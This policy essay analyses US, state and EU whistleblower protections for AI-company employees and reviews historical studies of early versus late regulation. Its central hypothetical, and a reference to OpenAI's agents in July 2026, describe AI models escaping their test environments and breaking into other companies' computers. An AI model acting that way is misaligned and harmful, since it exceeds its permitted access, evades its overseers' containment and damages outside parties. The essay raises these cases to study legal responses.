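*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts judged each measure against four types of risk: disruption of critical services such as power and water, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

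Between 66% and 75% of respondents agreed that protecting whistleblowers would effectively reduce the risk, depending on the type of risk, and 99% thought it was technically feasible. Agreement was higher for incident reporting, at 70% to 91%, and ranged from 62% to 87% for outside audits before release. The researchers included whistleblower protection among the eight measures they recommended as priorities. Its narrow range of agreement makes sense, because employees can report any type of hidden problem, whereas audits can find only problems that auditors think to test for.

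The sample leaned towards people who were likely to favour such measures. About 40% of the experts worked in universities and 40% for nonprofits, but only six people (7.9%) worked in industry. Three of the six authors worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development the year before, but another, Rishi Bommasani, has argued that highly committal AI policies need strong evidence.

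Few governments had tried these measures, so even a balanced panel could offer only opinions about them. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Meeting those conditions is much of the difficulty in practice, as Lochridge's complaint to OSHA showed.

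## Legal texts: which warnings the law protects

United States law leaves large gaps in protection for employees who give warnings. Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for industries such as aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining, but none for AI, as Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. State laws fill some of these gaps, but the protection they give depends heavily on their exact wording.

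For example, a large developer in San Francisco might be running a cybersecurity test on an unreleased model. An engineer on the test comes to believe that the model could escape its test environment and break into other companies' computers, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. No rule forbids the test. The engineer reports the danger to a government office, and the company fires the engineer after finding out.

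### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the state's general whistleblower law. It covers reports to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Under the current wording, given in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026), the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation" of a statute or regulation. The employee can therefore be wrong about the violation but must believe there was one. According to a staff notice from CSUDH, a public university in California, the law also covers reports of working conditions that are unsafe for employees.

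This section probably wouldn't protect the engineer. The test breaks no rule, and the danger is to other companies' computers rather than to people in the office. A break-in would be a crime, but it hasn't happened, so the engineer would have to persuade a court that a possible future crime is enough.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, was supposed to help in such cases. According to AGORA's copy of the enacted text, it protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer may well qualify, since finding such risks is part of the job, but a colleague who maintains the test computers and notices the same weakness probably wouldn't.

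The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No reported harm from the July break-ins came close to that. An engineer who had predicted exactly what OpenAI's agents would do would therefore not have met this requirement, unless there was reasonable cause to think that the same weakness could lead to something much worse. The statute requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of such a disaster but sets no probability threshold for "material".

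Even then, the engineer has to report to the right office. SB 53 protects engineers who report a danger to California's Attorney General or to a federal authority. It doesn't list the state's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives companies' incident reports and has to let members of the public report incidents too. An engineer could easily assume that office was the right place to report.

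The engineer in the example would be in a much stronger position if the company had broken a promise in the safety framework it published under SB 53. If the framework said the company would run such tests only on computers with no internet connection, connecting those computers would break state law. Any employee could then report the violation to any government agency under section 1102.5, however small the danger. But this protection depends on what the company chose to promise, so employees have less to report when the framework is vague.

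SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This could get a warning past an executive in a hurry to ship a product, but a quarterly schedule may be too slow when the warning concerns a risky test already under way.

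### New York and the European Union

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report something they reasonably believe breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It applies to every industry and sets no minimum number of deaths. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions that include cases of imminent and serious danger.

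If the engineer worked in the company's New York office, the dispute would be over what the model might break into. Breaking into a hospital's network would clearly involve public safety, while breaking into a software company's might not. Illinois law protects reports of danger in similar terms, according to LawAI.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, under Article 87 of the Act. A report must concern a breach, but the term includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without clearly violating them. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them, so a report that a company had ignored this risk could be protected.

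The engineer would face two obstacles. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before the company puts it on the market, so the company could argue that its duties had not begun. The directive also works through the employment laws of the member states, so someone who loses a job in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it, while a colleague in Dublin or Paris would have a much better chance.

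### The federal bill and the defence bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give nationwide protection to people who report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

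This bill would probably protect the engineer. A model that breaks into computers is easier to treat as a national security issue than a public health one, and an employee can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. The words "failure to appropriately respond" could still cause trouble for someone who went to the government on the day of the discovery, before the company had a chance to respond. Telling a manager first, in writing, would produce better evidence of a failure.

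*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses a similar hypothetical, in which a company releases a model that could carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Damage of $50 million would be a twentieth of SB 53's threshold for property damage, so an employee seeking protection under that law would have to rely on the risk of deaths and injuries. The federal bill sets no dollar threshold.

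Grassley's bill has made little progress. According to the U.S. Senate's *S. 1792* (2025), the Senate received the bill on 15 May 2025 and sent it to its health, education and labour committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. As of June 2026, the *S. 1792* page on Legisletter, an unofficial tracker, showed no further action.

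Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections that month as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it has a better chance than one that needs its own vote. Representative Jay Obernolte's office also included a section against retaliation in its June draft of a broader AI law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

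The proposed amendment might not make it into the defence bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the version that the full House had passed with one from a Senate committee. By early December 2026 neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment had become law, so the engineer could not rely on either. If Congress finishes the defence bill without the protections, their supporters will have to start again in January.

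### A different listener or a different speaker

The engineer's protection is about the same if they tell a manager instead of a government office, because all these laws cover internal reports. Section 1102.5 still requires a legal violation, and SB 53 still requires a catastrophic risk. Telling someone outside both the company and the government is much riskier, and people who aren't ordinary employees have less protection to begin with.

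| Law | The engineer's original report | Report to a private evaluator | Report to a journalist | Contractor reports to an official | Unpaid tester reports to an official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Probably unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| SB 53 | Protected only if the risk is catastrophic and the office is on the list | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
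| New York | Protected if the danger is to public health or safety | Unprotected | Unprotected | As for an employee | Probably unprotected |
| EU directive | Protected if it concerns a breach of the AI Act | Normally unprotected | Protected in some circumstances | As for an employee | Possibly protected |
| Federal bill (not law) | Probably protected | Unprotected | Unprotected | As for an employee | Unprotected |

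Companies rely on private evaluators for much of the serious testing. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with one of them, METR. Even if he is right, neither of California's laws lists private evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. A warning to CAISI would be different because CAISI is part of the federal government. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would also give employees an official to talk to on site.

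The EU directive is the only one of these laws that can protect an employee who goes to the press. The employee must normally have reported to the authorities first and waited, usually three months, without appropriate action being taken. An employee can go public at once if they have reason to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that the authorities would not deal with the report properly. An American employee whose report to the government gets no response has no equivalent protection for going to the press.

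SB 53 bans agreements that stop covered employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or the right people inside the company, but not agreements that only stop them from telling journalists. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers, describes the ban more broadly, as covering confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly.

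Contractors have more protection in New York and Europe than in California, where both laws protect only employees. A California court may still decide that someone a company calls a contractor is legally an employee. The federal bill explicitly covers contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays for the work, so it would not protect an academic who tests a model without pay. Sayidali and colleagues add that a company can use its terms of service to cut off an outside tester's access. They accept that this is sometimes fair, because some testers do break the terms, but a company could also cut off a tester who had found something embarrassing.

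### Secrecy agreements, shares and proof

Employees may not know that they have a legal right to report. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in March 2026 that sweeping secrecy agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI company employee who knew of no government channel for reporting and believed that using one would have broken the confidentiality agreements.

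The federal bill would make such agreements unenforceable against a whistleblower and stop companies from forcing disputes over retaliation into private arbitration. But it wouldn't punish a company for writing the agreement, and someone who reads it without a lawyer may still believe they could be sued.

The SEC deals with this problem more directly. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the commission, and the SEC can penalise a company for an agreement that does so, even if the agreement never silenced anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty, but concede that companies still write such agreements.

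OpenAI employees relied on this rule in their 2024 complaint. They alleged that the company required staff to give up any reward for whistleblowing and to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public promises on safety. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument is weak as a general protection, because a company that had promised nothing could build something equally dangerous without misleading anyone.

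SB 53 borrows part of the SEC's approach by forbidding a developer even to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. However, its fines cover only breaches of developers' other duties, such as publishing a framework and reporting incidents, and not these contracts.

Companies can also use shares to put pressure on staff. Much of an AI researcher's pay may be in shares that aren't traded on a stock exchange, so the researcher depends on the company to arrange a sale. Daniel Kokotajlo faced losing shares he had already earned. The federal bill forbids companies from discriminating in the terms of employment "or post-employment", which a court could read as covering a threat to take shares back or to exclude someone from a sale. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to make that coverage explicit.

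Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year, is out of work for one year and loses shares worth $2 million. The federal bill would double the lost pay to $600,000. If the court also awarded the value of the shares as damages, the engineer would recover the full loss. If it decided that their value was too speculative, the engineer would win the case but still be $1.7 million worse off, before any other damages.

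To win, the employee must also prove why the company acted, and companies rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for reporting a danger. SB 53 and the federal bill both make the reason easier to prove than in an ordinary lawsuit. The employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. If it blamed the engineer for copying confidential files, for example, evidence that it had dismissed other people for the same thing would help its case.

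These rules are less useful against slower forms of retaliation, such as a missed promotion or a transfer to dull work, which may have several plausible innocent explanations. Delay can also wear people down. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing under the aviation law. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate his claim of retaliation. The federal AI bill would use the aviation law's procedure, but would let an employee go to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided within 180 days.

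### Trade secrets, leaks, vague standards and grudges

Companies have good reasons to fear a very broad whistleblower law. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a competitor could get years of research by hiring one employee. A public report that explained exactly how a model could help with an attack might also help an attacker. Section 1102.5 does not cover revealing trade secrets, according to Legalfina's *Section § 1101*. None of the American laws in the table protects disclosure to a competitor or the public.

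Wilson and colleagues reply that an employee can often report that a model failed a safety test without revealing how the company built the model, and that there are few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets. But there may be more cases than are publicly known, because a company whose secrets have leaked may prefer to settle quietly. A government office that receives a report could also leak it. SB 53 reduces this risk, but doesn't eliminate it, by exempting employees' reports from public-records requests and telling officials to weigh the risks to security and trade secrets before they pass a report on.

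Trade secret law may also leave a gap in the federal bill's protection. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if their purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer in the example suspects no violation. Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so the company could argue that describing the model to an official was unlawful and so not protected. A court might well reject that argument, because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could avoid the dispute by extending the trade secret immunity to reports of danger.

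"Substantial and specific danger" is less precise than "more than 50 people", but federal employees have had protection under nearly the same words for decades, so courts have practice applying them. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be, and in 2010 it found that some of her warnings qualified. She got her job back the following year.

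By those standards, a report that a particular model can escape from a particular test has a good chance of being protected. A prediction that AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade probably wouldn't qualify, since courts would find it hard to judge its likelihood or timing. Bullock and Arnold also expect that the federal bill would not protect fears of highly speculative harms. SB 53's precise casualty threshold may not make an employee's decision any easier, because nobody testing a model can tell whether an escape would injure 40 people or 60.

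An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could also report a danger to make dismissal harder. The requirement of a reasonable belief excludes invented dangers, and a company can still dismiss the employee if it can prove an independent reason, though it would have to pay lawyers to do so. Bullock and Arnold call the burden minimal because a company only has to refrain from retaliating, but this overlooks the legal costs of a company wrongly accused of it. Still, they report that Martin Casado and Dean Ball, who are usually wary of AI regulation, reacted favourably to the whistleblower protections in an early version of SB 53.

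### Whether late amendments hollowed out SB 53

That early version covered different people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted. Comparing the draft LawAI described in 2025 with the enacted text supports the claim that eligibility narrowed, but some other changes broadened the law.

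| | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and contractors of frontier developers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Crimes by the model itself | With "limited human intervention" | With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Reportable misconduct | False or misleading statements about managing the risk | Any breach of the law's duties for developers |

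Before the final changes to SB 53, TechNet and other industry groups opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Their opposition doesn't show that they asked for the narrower definition of an employee. Supporters argued that the bill strengthens protection for staff at frontier companies, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

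The critics are right about reports of danger. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic, so he probably wouldn't have counted as a covered employee even if he had taken specific test results to the Attorney General. The people who build a model may notice a problem before the safety team does, but the final text doesn't cover most of them. The lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government add that SB 53 doesn't expressly let a whistleblower recover lost earnings or compensation for distress, though it provides for lawyers' fees and court orders against retaliation and leaves other legal remedies open.

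But "illusion" is too strong a word for the law as a whole. SB 53 created new duties for developers, and section 1102.5 lets every employee report a breach of them. Before 2026, an employee who saw a company ignore its own safety policy often had no legal violation to report.

From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports from covered employees, without names. These summaries should start to show how staff use the law. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the companies were careful, that few employees qualified, or that those who did were afraid to report.

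## Studies of what early and late rules did

Legal protection may help an insider deliver a warning, but somebody still has to decide what rule, if any, to make in response. An early rule based on a sound warning might still have missed the danger or cost more than it saved. Historians who study late rules usually describe the harm and say little about what an earlier rule would have cost, while economists who study strict rules usually measure the cost and leave out the harm prevented.

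### Late rules for tobacco, fossil fuels and internet security

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of scholars how California should govern frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), drew partly on three historical cases in which governments acted late or weakly.

Research in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they stressed the uncertainty and supported research groups that would call for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive explained. In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, and two years later the federal government required a one-line warning on cigarette packs. The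 companies had lobbied for this warning in place of anything stronger. South Dakota had considered requiring a skull and crossbones, but the weak federal rule overrode the states' efforts. A weak federal AI law could likewise override California's efforts to regulate AI.

Lawsuits eventually brought out the companies' internal documents. In 1998 the four largest cigarette manufacturers settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general and agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The settlement doesn't measure how much harm the delay did, because that would require an estimate of how many people would have given up smoking, or never started, if the companies had been honest in 1954.

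The oil industry also had early warnings from its own experts. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, described a 25% rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic. Measured from 1968, the actual rise was about 14%, so the report was right that levels would rise but overestimated how much. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to figures that Bommasani and colleagues cite. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

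The California report cites the Stern Review, a study for the British government, to show what delay can cost. The review estimated that failing to act on climate change would cost 5% of GDP a year, and possibly up to 20%, while acting would cost about 1%. These figures depend heavily on how much weight people living centuries from now are given, and the economist William Nordhaus thought Stern gave them too much. The figures also compare acting with not acting at all, so they don't measure the cost of starting in 2006 instead of 1980.

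The dangers of poor internet security were discussed openly. A 1976 article in a computing journal described 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems safer. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that spread to between 5% and 10% of machines on the internet within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses remained, and they became harder to remove as businesses came to depend on the network. Bommasani and colleagues write that this now costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but they also cite losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, and even 0.9% would be well over $100 billion. Neither figure shows how much a security rule in the 1970s would have saved, or whether it would have slowed the growth of a network that later proved very useful.

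### Whether demands for more evidence caused the delay

Critics of "evidence-based" AI policy cite tobacco and oil companies to show that calls for more evidence can be a way to delay regulation. The history only partly supports them. Before 1964, the tobacco companies' campaign probably delayed action, because officials could still treat it as an open question whether smoking caused cancer. But Congress didn't let the FDA regulate cigarettes until 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General had settled that question. Doubt about cancer can't explain most of that delay. Smoking was popular, and the industry had money, provided jobs and had allies in Congress.

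Doubt explains even less in the case of climate change. The companies' findings agreed with those of independent scientists, and President Johnson's science advisers had warned about carbon dioxide in 1965, so the government could have acted without seeing the companies' documents. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Its objections were about costs and fairness. Demands for more evidence seem to have played little part in the internet case.

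Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and the manufacturers asked for more evidence, much as tobacco companies had. But in 1987, only thirteen years later, governments agreed on a treaty to cut production. A handful of companies made most of the gases, and they could develop substitutes. Casting doubt on the evidence probably works best where a rule would be expensive or unpopular anyway.

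A rule that forces AI companies to publish their test results may therefore achieve less than its supporters hope. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency necessary but insufficient. They recommend both outside checks on companies' claims and the kind of whistleblower protection that SB 53 later adopted. They also warn against assuming that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies. Many AI companies have published safety policies and warned about their own products, while tobacco companies denied that theirs were dangerous.

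### The 1962 drug amendments

Economists can measure the losses from drug regulation more directly, because new drugs are easy to count. Under a 1938 law, an American company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to reject it. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 on expensive drugs that didn't do what their makers claimed. Congress might not have acted on this complaint without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over tests on people. This system is close to the licensing that some lawmakers want for AI models.

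Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments, he built a statistical model from 15 years of earlier data. It predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole difference, about 25 a year, to the amendments.

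Peltzman then used prices and sales to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. He put the net loss at roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, equal to a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs. The law seemed to save patients very little money on useless drugs. If they had been wasting money on such drugs before 1962, sales should have fallen sharply as doctors learned from experience, but sales held up well.

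He also checked whether experts thought the newer drugs were better. California's public assistance programme had a list of approved drugs, compiled with expert advice, that included 43% of the drugs introduced from 1946 to 1962 but only 29% of those introduced from 1964 to 1970. In Illinois, the figures were 31% and 27%. If most of the drugs the amendments kept out had been useless, a larger share of the newer drugs than of the older ones should have been listed.

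The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model treats this fall as temporary and predicts a recovery, but 15 data points are weak evidence for that. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that he attributed to regulation everything his model couldn't explain. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious regardless of the law, and better science had made safety tests more expensive.

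Britain provides a rough check, since its companies faced many of the same scientific problems under different rules. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it introduced only 0.52 times as many. That is a relative fall of 54%, compared with the 66% that Peltzman's model implies for the same years. He argued that the British comparison understates the effect, because American rules also discouraged British companies that hoped to sell in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues reject the explanation that only unimportant drugs disappeared. New drugs' share of total sales fell from 20% in 1957–61 to 5.5% in 1967–71. The amendments probably deprived patients of many useful drugs, though perhaps fewer than Peltzman thought.

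Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker. Steady sales show that doctors believed a drug worked, but an ineffective but harmless pill can also sell steadily if it is advertised well. The amendments led the FDA to review drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31%) ineffective. Many were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman counted separately, so the review doesn't directly contradict his result, but it makes it hard to believe that ineffective drugs were a trivial problem.

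Peltzman's article left out drug safety, the omission that matters most for the comparison with AI. Thalidomide injured about 10,000 children worldwide. If preventing one such injury was worth $1 million at the time (an invented figure), preventing a disaster of that size would have been worth $10 billion, or 25 to 30 years of Peltzman's estimated losses. The law's benefits would then exceed those losses if it prevented one such disaster every 20 years but not if it prevented one a century, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

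An article published by the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that the 1962 amendments wouldn't have stopped thalidomide. The FDA was still reviewing the drug under the old law when the reports from Europe arrived, and might well have approved it later. The article quotes two drug researchers who believed that even the new rules would not have kept it off the market. Rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, are much less sensitive to it than people are. This is a good objection to the usual claim that the disaster proved the need for the law that followed. But the case also shows the value of a slow review, which let the FDA learn from what happened to European patients. An AI regulator would rarely have that advantage, since companies tend to release a model in many countries at about the same time.

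Congress later corrected some of the law's side effects. Expensive trials had made it unprofitable to develop drugs for rare diseases, so the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered tax credits and seven years without competition from similar drugs. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, report that the number of drugs for rare diseases grew more than fivefold between 1979 and 1998, while the number of other drugs less than doubled. They caution that companies would have developed some of these drugs anyway. Congress took 21 years to make this correction, whereas the NIH began to relax its recombinant DNA guidelines after little more than two years.

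### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018, limits how companies use personal data. Violators risk fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Like the drug amendments, the GDPR makes companies take precautions with every product, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much, presumably because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Using a model of supply and demand, the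 researchers estimated that consumers would, in the long run, lose about 32% of the value they got from apps.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had probably removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google had announced its first large-scale removal of old apps that no longer met its technical standards. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, and another half a million had gone by the end of April, before the law took effect. This timing fits poorly with the model used by Janßen and colleagues, in which existing apps leave only when the law takes effect. Apple's app store had no similar drop, although its users also have rights under the GDPR.

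This is a strong objection to the claim about disappearing apps. It is weaker against the fall in new apps, since removing old apps doesn't stop anybody from launching new ones, though Google had also tightened its checks on new apps. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law evidently had some effect, but probably a smaller one than the main estimates suggest.

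Studies of investment have a better comparison group. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. The effect was strongest for new companies and those that relied on data.

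A later study by the same three economists and Mario Leccese, based on 97,717 deals, separated investors by location. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises the results. European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. The decline in American investment became smaller over time. The study found no significant fall in European deals by European investors. Two of the four economists acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy group.

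Such comparisons can exaggerate a loss if investors move money from one group to the other. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals, and the law causes investors to move 10 of them from Europe to America. Europe then has 90 and America 110, so Europe is 18% behind, although it has lost only 10% of its deals and the worldwide total is unchanged.

None of these studies estimates the value of privacy. Apps did become less intrusive after the GDPR, though that continued an earlier trend, and Janßen and colleagues didn't estimate what the change was worth. They write that the law came at a substantial cost "whatever the privacy benefits", which fairly describes what they measured. Judging the law by the 32% loss alone assumes that those benefits were worth nothing.

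### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a more direct test of early AI rules. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, about nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by use. It banned a few uses, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and required openness about some others. This scheme suits a program that only ranks job applications but fits a general-purpose model badly, because the model's developer can't list everything that customers will do with it.

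The drafters can't blame this entirely on unpredictable technology, because OpenAI had published GPT-3, already a general-purpose model, almost a year before the proposal. EU governments began to discuss rules for such systems in late 2021, and ChatGPT then made the problem impossible to ignore. Parliament and the governments added a chapter on general-purpose models and agreed on the main terms in December 2023. The final law appeared in July 2024.

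The companies' duties for high-risk systems depend in practice on technical standards, which explain how to meet the law's general requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated guide, explains that a company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August, but they missed both dates. The first standard came out in October 2026, and the rest are still unfinished.

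The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, set out to amend the EU's AI Act. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and member governments approved it on 29 June. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

| Date | What begins to apply | Original date, if changed |
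|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models | |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Added in 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 |
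| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 |

Since February 2025, the European Union had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces this with a softer duty to support such learning, because the stricter one didn't suit every company. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, therefore goes slightly too far in stating that they rolled back nothing already in force.

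There is little evidence so far of how the Act has affected developers. In the regulation, lawmakers acknowledge that missing standards and slow national preparations had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", but they give no measurement. Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Their different choices show that companies disagreed about the burden, but not how large it was.

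It is too early to read much into the lack of evidence on the AI Act's effects. The GDPR affected investment far less between 2016, when the EU passed it, and 2018, when companies first had to comply, than it did afterward. The AI Act's most burdensome duties haven't begun yet, so their main costs may not show up in data until 2028 or later. Researchers will also struggle to separate the Act's effects from those of the GDPR, Europe's energy prices and its smaller supply of venture capital.

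The early draft of the Act was badly targeted, but lawmakers were able to add general-purpose models, largely because they hadn't finished it. If the EU had passed the Act within a year, ChatGPT would have been released under a law that hardly mentioned systems like it. Even with the addition, the first duties for such models began just over 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

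The chapter that lawmakers added late began on time, while the high-risk rules from the original draft did not. The newer chapter was not only better informed but also easier to put into practice, because it covers a few large companies, which can follow a flexible code of practice instead of formal standards. The high-risk rules cover thousands of products in many industries and needed dozens of technical documents.

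Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing those demands doesn't reduce them. The delay may also have rewarded companies that did nothing to prepare. But the same amendment added the new bans on sexual images within thirteen months of the Commission's proposal. The EU can change the Act fairly quickly when the harm is obvious and few people defend it, but it seems to take longer to correct an expensive requirement.

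### Measuring protection from a danger that has not occurred

Researchers can estimate how many lives seat belts save because crashes happen every day and some people wear belts while others don't. The US road safety agency estimates that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. Nobody can make a similar comparison for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened.

Waiting for more data wouldn't help much. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without a rule, and the rule, if it works, halves this to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% if the rule is useless and 95% if it works. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the rule works should be only about 51% confident after ten years without a catastrophe, and about 62% confident after a hundred. Meanwhile, economists could measure the rule's cost within two or three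 years. After a decade, the published evidence would be almost entirely about costs, even if the rule was excellent.

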